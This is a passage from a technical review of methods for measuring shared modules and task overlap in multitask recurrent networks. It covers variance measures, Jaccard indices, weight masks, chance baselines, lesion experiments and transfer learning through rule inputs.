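As a baseline, Yang, Wang and their co-workers rotated the network's activity at random in state space and recalculated FTV. The rotation preserves all distances between states, but it clearly changed the FTV distributions. For example, if two tasks each use a single, different unit, a 45° rotation changes the units' FTVs from +1 and −1 to 0. FTV therefore measures how individual units are shared, and a low or high value doesn't determine how much the tasks' subspaces overlap.

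### Sequential training and monkey recordings

The networks described so far learned all their tasks together, whereas adult animals usually learn laboratory tasks one after another. Yang, Wang and their colleagues therefore trained some networks on seven tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials for each task. They trained DM 1 together with DM 2, and Ctx DM 1 together with Ctx DM 2, so that neither modality had an advantage.

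Learning a new task can overwrite the weights that an old one needs. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{cont} = c \sum_k \Omega_k \left(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is a weight or other parameter, $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $c$ sets the overall strength. The importance $\Omega_k$ is large if changes in that parameter greatly reduced the error on earlier tasks. Unimportant weights can still change freely.

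For Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, the FTV distribution had three strong peaks in networks trained in sequence without the penalty, as in the disjoint-equal shape. With the penalty, it had a strong central peak and only small ones at the ends, so most units took part in both tasks. Both groups of networks learned the tasks in sequence, so training order alone does not explain the difference. Protecting old weights apparently led the network to reuse existing units instead of forming a separate group for each task. The distribution also had mainly a single peak in networks where only some of the connections could change.

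The researchers then compared these results with recordings from the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in eye movements, in two macaques performing similar context-dependent tasks. The neurons' FTV distribution had one broad peak, more like that of the networks with protected weights. This suggests that an adult brain may adapt existing circuits to a new task even after months of practice.

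The evidence for this is limited because noise also moves FTV towards zero. A neuron with a true variance of 1 in one context and 0 in the other has an FTV of 1, but if noise adds 0.5 to both variances, the FTV falls to 0.5. The researchers could switch off noise in the networks but not in the monkeys. They averaged the recordings over trials and reduced 36 stimulus conditions to four because the variance estimates were otherwise too noisy. They also checked how much variance remained after shuffling the trials. A broad central peak could come from truly mixed neurons, noise or both.

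### The Jaccard index

A count requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each task uses each component. If A and B are the sets of components that two tasks use, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is the number of components that both tasks use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. It is 0 if the tasks share no components and 1 if they use the same set.

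In the four-unit example, the result depends on how much variance a unit needs before it counts as used.

| Variance threshold | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | J for tasks 1 and 2 | J for tasks 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a, d | a | c, d | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.01 | a, b, d | a, b | c, d | 2/3 | 1/4 |

Lowering the threshold adds the weakly varying unit b to tasks 1 and 2. This raises their overlap but reduces the overlap between tasks 1 and 3, because b adds to the units used by either task without adding to the units they share. Lowering the threshold can therefore raise or lower the overlap, depending on the pair of tasks.

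The measured overlap also depends on the denominator. At the higher threshold, tasks 1 and 2 share half of the units that either uses, but only a quarter of the network. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the Jaccard index, which it calls "intersection over union", and a second measure that divides the number of shared components by the size of the smaller set. The second measure is 1 for tasks 1 and 2 at both thresholds, because task 1 uses every unit that task 2 uses. Reporting both measures shows whether one task's units are all used by the other or the two sets only partly overlap.

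### A mask for each task

Other researchers count shared weights instead of units. A modularity score for the wiring cannot provide this count because it does not show which tasks use the connections within a group. For example, Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained networks on tasks from the 20-task set and used the absolute recurrent weights to calculate the modularity score Q, which measures how strongly connections concentrate within groups. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks with 16 or 25 units, but showed no clear relationship with it in networks with 64 units.

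Csordás and colleagues instead find a subset of weights that is sufficient for each task. They first train a network on the whole problem and freeze its weights. Then they train a mask for one task, with an adjustable number $l_i$ for each weight. On each training step, the mask keeps weight i with probability

$$\sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

and otherwise sets it to zero. The probabilities start at 0.9. Training minimises the error on the chosen task plus a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$, which pushes the probabilities down unless keeping a weight helps. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. The researchers repeat the process for the next task with the same frozen weights and compare the masks.

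Each mask value must be 0 or 1 because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training treats the choice as smooth when calculating how to adjust each $l_i$.

### The same sum, computed twice

Csordás and colleagues used an experiment called double addition to test whether networks reuse weights when they perform the same operation twice. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. An ideal modular network could route both pairs of numbers through a single adder.

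The researchers tested a feedforward network, in which signals pass through each layer once, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The feedforward network received one pair at a time. In one version, the LSTM received both pairs together for six steps. In another, it received one pair for three steps and then the other for three.

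Both kinds of network shared few weights between the sums, and none in the first and last layers. The design largely explains the lack of sharing in those outer layers, because a connection from the inputs for a and b cannot help with c + d, so the low sharing in the hidden layers is more informative.

To check whether the two sets of weights were independent, the researchers removed the weights in one sum's mask. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%.

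| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, pairs together | Mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, pairs together | Mask for c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Mask for a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Mask for c + d | 99% | 3% |

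The separation was less clean when they removed weights only from the hidden layers and kept the input and output weights needed for the full problem. Accuracy on the other sum fell to about 62% in the feedforward network but stayed at 97% or more in the LSTM that received both pairs together. This LSTM had apparently learned addition twice, in nearly independent sets of weights.

The method can detect sharing. Csordás and colleagues edited a trained feedforward network so that its hidden layers carried no information about which pair was being added, which forced both sums to use the same hidden weights. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in those layers.

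MemoryPro and MemoryAnti may still store directions in shared weights, because they use the same stimulus inputs and outputs, whereas the two sums had separate ones. A closer comparison is another experiment by Csordás and colleagues, in which an extra input specified whether the network should add or multiply two numbers. Both operations used the same number inputs and outputs, and the networks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. Removing the weights in the addition mask reduced the LSTM's accuracy on multiplication to 6%, so multiplication relied heavily on weights used for addition. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

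The Jaccard index is also limited by the relative sizes of the two sets. The multiplication mask used 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so even if it had included every one of addition's weights, the index would have been only 1/3.8, or about 26%.

### An exact signature for each weight

A mask identifies weights that are sufficient together. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* starts from individual weights instead. Its feedforward network learned five calculations, or rules, under a penalty that favours small or zero weights. When the experimenters silenced weight q, its score for rule r was the squared change in that rule's output, averaged over inputs:

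$$S_{r,q} = \left\langle \left\| f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x) \right\|^2 \right\rangle_x$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the network's normal output for rule r with input x, and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the output without weight q. For each rule and each weight matrix, they selected the weights with scores in the top quarter and above a tiny minimum. A weight's signature is the exact set of rules for which they selected it, one of the 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets of rules.

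This is close to an exact measure of overlap. A weight with the signature {1, 3} counts as shared by rules 1 and 3 only. Counting all the weights whose signatures include both 1 and 3 gives the numerator of the Jaccard index for that pair.

But a signature treats a weight that barely passes the cut-off in the same way as one that dominates the calculation. The study therefore also measures how concentrated each weight's effect is. If $p_r$ is the share of a selected weight's total score that belongs to rule r, after scaling for the size of each rule's output, its concentration is

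$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

Among weights with a two-rule signature, one that serves both rules equally scores 0.375, while one whose effect is split 90% to 10% scores 0.775. The study averages this score over all selected weights, giving more influence to those with larger effects. At the end of training, the median in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without the sparsity penalty and 0.883 with a strong penalty, so under the strong penalty the important weights there mostly served one rule each.

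To apply the method to a recurrent network, researchers would have to run each task with its own rule input and measure changes in the output throughout the trial. The feedforward network computed all five answers at once and sent them to separate groups of output units, but a recurrent network trained on the 20 tasks performs one task at a time and uses the same outputs for all of them.

The number of measurements should be manageable. Testing all 65,536 recurrent weights of a 256-unit network on 20 tasks would involve about 1.3 million combinations of weight and task. The feedforward study profiled all 194,700 weights for five rules, or nearly a million combinations, although each recurrent trial would take many more steps. A version of the method that needs less computation, using the gradient of the output to estimate the effect of removing a weight, gave a consistent pattern in the feedforward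 network.

It is harder to determine when a task needs a weight, because a recurrent weight acts at every step and a small early change can grow or fade as it passes through the network again. Silencing a weight for the whole trial would show that a task needs it, but not whether the task needs it to take in, remember or report a direction. Researchers would have to silence it separately in each task period and allow for damage that carries over into the next.

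There would also be too many possible signatures. Fifteen tasks allow 32,767, and 20 tasks allow 1,048,575, which is 16 times the number of recurrent weights. Most signatures would have no weights, so counts for pairs of tasks would be easier to interpret. The rule-input weights would need a separate count, because each serves a single task by design and including them would make the network look more specialised than its recurrent part is.

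### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two sets can overlap a great deal by chance. If each of two tasks uses a random half of a network's 256 units, they share 64 units on average and use 192 between them, so the Jaccard index is about 1/3. More generally, if each task independently uses a proportion p of a large network, the expected index is about p/(2 − p).

A permutation test compares the observed overlap with overlaps that arise by chance. The simplest version keeps the number of units that each task uses but reassigns one task's units at random, recalculates the index, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of random results at least as high as the observed one. In the four-unit example at the higher threshold, task 2 uses one unit, and a random choice would fall within task 1's two units half of the time. The observed overlap of 1/2 therefore has a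 p-value of one half. The overlap of 2/3 at the lower threshold has the same p-value, so neither result is evidence that tasks 1 and 2 share units for any reason other than chance.

This test may still be too lenient. Suppose 100 units carry the stimulus in every task, and each task uses these and 28 others. Any two tasks would then have an index of at least 0.64, far above the chance level of 1/3. To show that two tasks are more closely related than most, researchers need to compare their overlap with that of other pairs.

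In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In six language models, they estimated each neuron's causal effect on each task, selected the top 0.1% for each task, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks. The index averaged 12.9% for pairs within a domain and 3.0% for pairs from different domains. Shuffling the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times rarely produced a difference as large as the real one (p < 0.0001).

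That test supports the grouping of tasks into domains, but it does not show whether tasks from different domains share more neurons than random sets would. Two random selections of 0.1% of neurons have an expected index of only 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times chance. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with selections from 0.05% to 5% of neurons. Indices from selections of different sizes are not directly comparable, because two random selections of 5% would have an expected index of 2.6%.

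Chance also affects the rule signatures. If the experimenters had selected a random quarter of the weights for each of the five rules, 52% of the weights with a signature would have been selected for exactly one rule. With a random 5%, it would have been 90%. Sparser selection therefore produces narrower signatures even without specialisation. The sparsity penalty reduces the number of selected weights, so if deeper layers keep fewer weights than earlier ones, this could explain part of the shift towards single-rule signatures there. When the experimenters kept only the weights for one rule, the network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others, which is separate evidence that the selected weights matter.

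High overlap also needs to be compared with a chance baseline. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) reports that all tasks shared 96.84% of the remaining weights in one simulated environment and 98.23% in another, after pruning had removed 12.82% and 33.37% of the weights, respectively. If two tasks each kept a random 87% of a network, their expected index would be 77%, and if they each kept a random two thirds, it would be 50%. The reported overlaps are higher, but lighter pruning could explain much of the difference between them and the low sharing in double addition.

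### Redundancy and equally good masks

Csordás and colleagues warn that if the penalty α is too low, tasks can seem to share more weights than they do, because the masks keep weights that neither task needs. If α is too high, the masks lose necessary weights. They recommend training a mask on the full problem, raising α until accuracy begins to fall, and then lowering it until accuracy is adequate, for example above 95% of the original. Networks that are too small to learn the problem well also tend to share more weights across tasks, so a high overlap may reflect limited capacity more than a common computation.

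A mask might create a computation that the original network did not perform. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), which keeps the best 5% of weights for each subtask, notes that masks can find subnetworks that perform well inside untrained, random networks. Its masks worked substantially better on trained networks, which supports using them to measure what training produced. Csordás and colleagues tested this differently, by masking only the early or only the late layers. If the mask had changed the computation, the masked half should no longer have worked with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except the large double-addition network with its early layers masked.

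Networks often contain redundant units and weights, and each method counts them differently. Suppose two units carry identical signals and either would be enough for a task. Task variance counts both as used, a mask with a suitable penalty keeps one, and silencing them one at a time may count neither. Silencing can miss weights in the same way. For example, a unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative might receive an excitatory input of 2 and two inhibitory inputs of −3, each through its own weight. Silencing either inhibitory weight leaves the total at −1 and the output at 0, so both weights score zero, yet silencing both raises the output to 2. The October 2026 study of sparse networks acknowledges that its method can miss redundant pathways and interactions of this kind.

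Redundancy can also make the overlap between two masks arbitrary. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and either copy could serve both tasks, the masks may select the same copy, giving an index of 1, or different copies, giving 0. Researchers can check for this by training several masks for the same task. Csordás and colleagues did so in image classifiers, with pairs of image classes as the tasks, and found an average index of 0.9326 between two such masks, so the choice between equivalent subnetworks had little effect there.

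When Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden weights selected for one sum from the double-addition networks, leaving the input and output layers complete, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem, but they do not know why the effect appears only with complete input and output layers. Low overlap between two masks therefore shows that the tasks can run on largely separate weights, but not that they do so in the intact network.

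## Does damaging or reusing a module affect the tasks it should?

A unit can be active during a task that the network would perform equally well without it. Researchers therefore need causal tests to show that tasks depend on the clusters found from activity. They can damage a cluster and see which tasks the network then performs worse, or train the network on a new task that needs the cluster's computation and see whether it learns quickly.

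A unit's activity during a task can be a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports the effects of lesioning language-model units chosen for their strong activity in either social reasoning or mathematical tasks. On three tests of social reasoning, lesioning the "mathematical" units did more damage than lesioning the "social" ones. Lesioning the least active units also reduced performance. A drop after a single lesion is therefore weak evidence that the lesioned units serve that task in particular, until researchers compare it with the effects of other lesions and the effects on other tasks.

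### Silencing one cluster at a time

Yang, Wang and their co-workers lesioned each of the 12 clusters in their example network and measured performance on all 20 tasks. Using these results and the variances, they identified one cluster specialised for anti tasks and two specialised for decision-making tasks.

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare across tasks because a network that has failed completely would score higher on some tasks than on others. The researchers counted a response as correct if it was within 36° of the target, so random responses would be correct 20% of the time. A network that could no longer respond would fail every Go trial but still be correct on the half of DMS trials that require no response. The same damage could therefore lower accuracy by up to 100 percentage points in Go and only 50 in DMS.

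### The context-dependent decision circuit

The researchers looked more closely at Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, in which the network has to ignore one modality. They lesioned each of the three groups of units they had separated using FTV cut-offs: group 1 (engaged mainly in Ctx DM 1), group 2 (mainly in Ctx DM 2) and group 12 (equally in both).

| Lesioned group | Ctx DM 1 | Ctx DM 2 | DM 1, DM 2 and MultSen DM |
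|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Intact | Intact |
| 2 | Intact | Fails | Intact |
| 12 | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |

Groups 1 and 2 show a double dissociation: lesioning group 1 harms Ctx DM 1 and spares Ctx DM 2, while lesioning group 2 does the reverse. The first lesion alone could be explained by Ctx DM 1 being more fragile, but the second lesion rules this out.

DM 1 also relies on modality 1, yet it survived the loss of group 1. The connections suggest why:

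- Modality 1 sends strongly tuned input to group 1 but not to group 2.
- Group 12 receives tuned input directly from both modalities.
- Groups 1 and 2 excite their own units, inhibit each other and excite group 12.
- The rule input for Ctx DM 2 inhibits group 1, and the one for Ctx DM 1 inhibits group 2.

On a Ctx DM 1 trial, the rule input suppresses group 2, so group 1 can strengthen the modality 1 signal that reaches group 12. DM 1 has no competing signal from modality 2, so the direct input to group 12 is probably enough. Group 1 is therefore better described as a module for selecting modality 1 than as the only route for its signal through the network.

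The evidence that group 12 is a shared decision module also comes partly from these connections. The drops alone don't show that group 12 makes the decision, because a lesion that disturbed the whole network would also harm all five tasks. The researchers worked out this circuit in one example network, from average connections between units with similar preferred directions.

### Six lesions and their effects on fixed points

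Driscoll and colleagues asked why lesions harm some tasks and spare others. They lesioned six modules in a 128-unit softplus network trained on 15 tasks, silencing their units for the whole trial. They then compared the fixed points of the damaged and intact networks under the inputs of particular task periods.

| Module (unit clusters) | Tasks that fell | Tasks spared | Effect on fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
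| Delayed response (c) | Those with a delayed response, such as MemoryPro and MemoryAnti | Those without one | Little change in the stimulus period; in the response period, the ring no longer tilted enough to drive the output |
| Anti stimulus (f) | Anti tasks, such as MemoryAnti | Pro tasks, such as MemoryPro | Large change in MemoryAnti, little in MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 (g) | Those that need modality 1, such as IntegrationModality1 | Those that need only modality 2, such as IntegrationModality2 | Large change in IntegrationModality1, little in IntegrationModality2 |
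| Modality 2 (k) | Those that need modality 2, such as IntegrationModality2 | Those that need only modality 1, such as IntegrationModality1 | The reverse of the modality 1 lesion |
| Category memory (t and u) | Those that store a category, such as ReactCategoryPro | Those that store a continuous value, such as IntegrationModality1 | Large change in the memory and response periods of ReactCategoryPro, little in those of IntegrationModality1 |
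| Continuous memory (a and b) | Those that store a continuous value, such as IntegrationModality1 | Those that store a category, such as ReactCategoryPro | The reverse of the category memory lesion |

The two modality lesions form a double dissociation, as do the two memory lesions. The delayed-response lesion harms both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, while the anti-stimulus lesion harms only MemoryAnti, so these two lesions do not form a double dissociation for those tasks. This is expected if the tasks share a response module and MemoryAnti also needs its own module for the reversal.

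The fixed points show when in the trial the lesion disrupts the task, which can't be determined from accuracy. After the delayed-response lesion, the network's state in MemoryPro still moved to a stable fixed point during the stimulus period, in almost the same place as before the lesion. The network failed later, when the ring of fixed points should have tilted so that the stored direction could reach the output.

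A lesion that lasts the whole trial can have such a local effect because idle softplus units have almost no activity. A softplus unit with a total input of −5 has an activity of only 0.007, so setting it to zero changes very little. A tanh unit with the same input has an activity of almost −1, so setting it to zero is a large disturbance. This may partly explain why Saha and colleagues could separate Anti and DM 1 by lesioning individual units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks, where the lesions caused too much collateral damage.

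The six lesions are strong evidence that this network's unit clusters support different computations, but weaker evidence about the clusters' exact boundaries, because the researchers merged two neighbouring clusters for each memory lesion. The researchers also associate the ring that stores directions with clusters a to d, so the delayed-response lesion of cluster c and the continuous-memory lesion of clusters a and b removed different parts of the population associated with the same ring.

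### Lesions for part of a trial

Silencing a cluster in one task period at a time tests more directly when a task needs it. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, did this in recurrent networks they trained to reproduce mouse behaviour and neural activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The mice heard two tones separated by a delay. After a second delay, they had to lick a spout if the tones matched.

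In the recordings, a stimulus cluster distinguished the tones while they played, and a memory cluster carried the identity of the first tone during the first delay and the upcoming choice during the second. In the model, silencing the stimulus cluster impaired performance only during the tones, and silencing the memory cluster impaired it only during the delays. Two periods of the same task thus shared the memory cluster as a module, although it stored different information in each. In the mice, the researchers inactivated the whole region, which reduced accuracy in nearly every period and could not separate the effects of the two clusters.

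Osako and colleagues also cut only the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster while the tones played. The model's performance fell even though they had not silenced any units in either cluster. A task can therefore fail because an intact module no longer receives its input, so a lesion of an early module can look like damage to a later one.

### How lesions can mislead

A lesion can create activity that never occurs in the intact network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many intervention methods and can be harmless or seriously misleading. For example, suppose unit A always has an activity of 2, and unit B's activity is max(0, s + A − 1), where the stimulus s is 0 or 1. B's activity is normally 1 or 2, depending on the stimulus. Setting A to 0 makes B's activity 0 for both stimuli,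 so the signal disappears. The lesion correctly shows that the task needs A's constant input, but it would be wrong to conclude that A carries the stimulus. Fixing A at its usual value of 2 would leave B unchanged, so comparing the two interventions can help distinguish a unit that provides constant input from one that carries the stimulus.

Redundancy can also hide a module's role. If two clusters can both store a direction, the network may perform well after losing either one. Lesioning a whole cluster accounts for redundancy among its own units, but not between clusters. Lesioning clusters in pairs would help, and it would be feasible in the example network of Yang, Wang and their co-workers, where 12 clusters form 66 pairs and would need 1,320 measurements across the 20 tasks. Accuracy can also hide smaller effects. Driscoll and colleagues used an 18° tolerance, so a lesion that shifted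 every response from exactly on target to 15° away would not lower the score.

If a cluster contains parts of two modules, lesioning it harms the tasks that need either one. Suppose half of a cluster's units store directions and the other half reverse them. Lesioning the whole cluster would harm both MemoryPro and Anti, even if these tasks had no units in common. Lesioning each half separately would show that the tasks depend on different units, so a claim that two tasks share a module is stronger if smaller lesions also harm both.

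Cluster lesions also miss units that the clustering excluded, such as those that signal only the rule. Researchers would have to lesion these units separately to complete the test.

Despite these problems, lesions can show how many units two tasks share. Suppose MemoryPro and MemoryAnti both depend on cluster c, and only MemoryAnti depends on cluster f. If each cluster had five units and neither task depended on any other units, the tasks would share 5 of 10 units, a Jaccard index of 0.5. This calculation requires a cut-off for how large a drop in performance counts as dependence. It also treats every unit in a harmful lesion as necessary, so it may count units that contribute nothing.

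### Learning a new task through its rule input

If a network already has the parts that a new task needs, it should be able to learn the task by learning only an input that activates them. Driscoll and colleagues tested this with MemoryAnti. They first trained all the weights of 256-unit networks on other tasks. They then froze everything except the 256 weights from a new rule input and trained these on MemoryAnti. The new input could push the network into a different part of state space, but it could not change the connections between units.

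They compared four kinds of pre-training, with five networks for each.

| Pre-training | Relevant parts available | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti stimulus, memory and delayed response | Fast and successful |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti stimulus, memory and delayed response | About as fast and successful |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory and delayed response, but no reversal | Slow and variable |
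| None | None | Much slower, or failed |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. Both groups of networks had learned MemoryPro and one other task, and they differed only in whether that other task was DelayAnti or DelayPro. MemoryAnti needs both memory, which MemoryPro supplies, and reversal, which DelayAnti supplies.

The untrained networks are a less precise control because their output weights, like their recurrent weights, were random and stayed frozen. Their failure could reflect a poor readout as much as a lack of suitable modules.

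Activity after learning supports the same interpretation. In networks that already knew DelayAnti and MemoryPro, MemoryAnti used nearly the same subspace as DelayAnti in the stimulus period and as MemoryPro later in the trial. Tracing the fixed points between the rule inputs also showed shared structures. Networks that had learned DelayPro instead formed a new fixed point for the stimulus period but still reused the old memory.

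The evidence for reuse in MemoryAnti is the difference in learning speed between pre-training conditions, since learning with frozen weights does not prove reuse on its own. A rule input acts like a change in the units' biases, and Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a sufficiently wide random network can approximate a broad class of dynamics by adjusting biases alone. In essence, suitable biases silence most of the network and leave a useful subnetwork active. In one experiment, a feedforward network with 32,000 hidden units and fixed random weights learned seven image classification tasks, each with its own biases.

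Yang, Wang and their co-workers had earlier tested whether the benefit of pre-training is specific to related tasks. They trained 20 networks on Go, Dly Go and Anti, and another 20 on Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2 and Ctx Dly DM 2. The first group then learned Dly Anti faster than the second, while the second learned Ctx Dly DM 1 faster. A general benefit of pre-training would not produce this crossover. The pattern held whether the researchers then trained all the connections or only those from the rule inputs. Even so, networks from the second group, which had not been trained on an anti task, slowly learned Dly Anti through the rule input alone. Preliminary analysis suggested that they reversed directions by engaging units whose preferred stimulus and response directions differed.

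### Tasks that transfer poorly

Driscoll and colleagues extended the test by leaving each of the 15 tasks out of training in turn, then training only that task's rule input with the other weights frozen. They compared the error early and late in learning with that of networks trained on that task alone with all weights free. For most tasks, the pretrained network had lower error early on. ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample ended with higher error than under full training, so the frozen network apparently lacked something these tasks require.

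These two tasks and ReactAnti each had a period whose row in the variance matrix correlated poorly with the rows of all other tasks. Low correlation predicted poor transfer in two of these three cases. ReactAnti was easy to learn with either method, so a task with unusual activity patterns may still be easy to learn through a new input.

Freezing the recurrent weights makes the test clean but is an artificial restriction. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* describes a learning rule that lets recurrent weights change while preserving the dynamics in subspaces that earlier tasks use. Networks trained this way reused similar dynamics across similar tasks and learned faster as a result. Yang, Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in a network trained on tasks in sequence with protected weights. It already performed well on DM 1, DM 2 and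 MultSen DM before training on them began.

### Why fast learning does not measure overlap

Fast learning shows that a network's existing parts are sufficient for a new task, but not how many units or weights the old and new tasks share. Suppose MemoryPro uses 100 units in each of two networks. The first network learns MemoryAnti with 90 of those units plus 10 others, and the second learns it with 40 of them plus 60 units from DelayAnti. Both could learn in the same number of trials, but the Jaccard index between MemoryPro and MemoryAnti would be 90/110, or 0.82, in the first network and 40/160, or 0.25, in the second.

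Lesioning a network after transfer could help to show whether a new task reuses existing modules. If MemoryAnti reuses the reversal from DelayAnti and the memory from MemoryPro, silencing the units for either part should harm it. Driscoll and colleagues ran their lesion and transfer experiments on different networks, so their results do not test this prediction.

Some newer systems avoid the problem by building in separate parts. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, the recurrent weights are a weighted sum of components, and the weighting depends on the epoch the system infers. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* uses a separate gating network to choose which module is active. Both systems learn new tasks quickly by recombining known parts, and researchers can use the weighting or gating to see which parts two tasks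 share. But the designers decided in advance what could count as a part, so this overlap may not match the overlap that develops in an ordinary network.

### Adding and subtracting rule inputs

Yang, Wang and their co-workers also tried to make a trained network perform a task without its own rule input and without any further training. Dly Go differs from Go by requiring a memory, and Dly Anti differs from Anti in the same way. This suggests the combination

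$$\text{Dly Anti} \approx \text{Anti} + (\text{Dly Go} - \text{Go})$$

The researchers set the rule inputs for Anti and Dly Go to +1 and the one for Go to −1, so the recurrent units received the sum of the Anti and Dly Go rule vectors minus the Go rule vector.

The network performed Dly Anti well with this combination, but not with Anti alone or with Anti + Dly Go. Similarly, among the combinations tested for Ctx Dly DM 1, Ctx Dly DM 2 + (Ctx DM 1 − Ctx DM 2) worked best. Both results come from 40 networks. The researchers found similar results when each rule activated a distributed set of 20 rule inputs, so the findings are not limited to one rule code.

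The networks' activity had the same structure. The researchers averaged each task's activity over stimuli at the end of the stimulus period to get one point in state space per task. The vector from Go to Dly Go was very similar to the vector from Anti to Dly Anti, and the weights from the rule inputs followed the same pattern. The network could therefore apply the difference between two rules to another task.

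The method failed for the matching tasks. DMS differs from DNMS in the same way as DMC differs from DNMC, so DMC + (DNMS − DNMC) should produce DMS, but the network could not perform DMS with this input. The trained network therefore did not represent the analogy in a form that addition could use. The matching tasks might still share modules, because a shared module might need an input that is not a simple sum of the other rules. Training a new rule input is a less restrictive test, since it can find any possible input vector. The related tasks ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample also transferred poorly on that test, although in different networks and with slightly different task definitions.

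## Can a network be modular when its individual units are not?

Clustering units and lesioning the clusters gives clear results in softplus networks but much weaker results in tanh networks. Tanh networks may have no modules, or they may have modules that do not correspond to particular groups of units. Deciding between these requires a test that does not assume that modules are made of individual units.

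### Which networks form clusters

Yang, Wang and their colleagues trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial recurrent weights, four weight penalty strengths and four activity penalty strengths. They counted the clusters in the networks that learned all 20 tasks and found that the activation function had by far the largest effect on the number of clusters.

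| Activation function | Range of activity | Levels off at high input? | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ) | Above 0 | No | More than five in over 80% of softplus and ReLU networks |
| ReLU, max(0, x) | 0 and above | No | As for softplus |
| ReTanh, max(0, tanh x) | 0 to 1 | Yes | Two, the minimum, in about 80% of ReTanh and tanh networks |
| Tanh | −1 to 1 | Yes | As for ReTanh |

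No plain recurrent network with tanh or ReTanh units learned all the tasks, so the results for these functions come only from gated networks, in which learned gates control how quickly each unit updates. The softplus and ReLU results come from both plain and gated networks. Gating made little difference to those results, so it probably does not explain the lack of clusters, but the experiment could not test whether a plain tanh network that learned all the tasks would form them.

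Two later studies trained plain tanh networks. Driscoll and colleagues did so on their 15 tasks by starting with larger recurrent weights, which stopped activity from dying out during training, and by using a learning rate ten times lower. Saha and colleagues reached more than 95% accuracy on each of 11 tasks. In both studies, tanh units were much less specialised than softplus units, so gating cannot fully explain the difference.

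It is less clear which property of the activation function matters. Yang, Wang and their co-workers linked clusters to functions that do not level off, while Driscoll and colleagues linked specialised units to functions that are never negative. The two explanations differ on ReTanh, which levels off but is never negative. In the first study, ReTanh behaved like tanh. In the second, networks with non-negative functions, including ReTanh, had sparse variance matrices, with many entries below 15% of the unit's maximum.

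Both results can be correct, because sparsity and the number of clusters are different quantities. Suppose half of the units vary only in the first ten tasks and the other half only in the last ten. Then half of the entries in the matrix are zero, so it is sparse, but the units form only two clusters.

### Clusters that no unit belongs to

Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks have clusters that do not line up with individual units. Their main evidence was that row correlations were similar in tanh and softplus networks. They also found shared memory structures in networks with different activation functions.

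A network of three units shows how correlations between tasks could reveal a division that is invisible in the units. Suppose tasks A and B both move the state back and forth along the direction (2, 2, 1)/3, while task C moves it along the perpendicular direction (1, −2, 2)/3. After dividing each unit's variances by its maximum, the rows of the variance matrix are:

| Task | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
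|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit varies in every task, and no entry is below 15%, so the matrix is not sparse. But the rows for A and B have a correlation of 1, while those for A and C have a correlation of −0.5, which shows that A and B belong together and C does not.

The correlations can also mislead. If task C moved the state along (2, −2, 1)/3 instead, its row would be identical to A's, although the two directions are 84° apart. This happens because the directions differ only in the signs of their entries, and variance doesn't depend on sign. Such a coincidence is unlikely in a large network, but similar rows are only indirect evidence of a shared subspace. Because the rows describe activity, they also can't show whether the network needs the hidden groups.

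### Do tanh networks contain the same modules?

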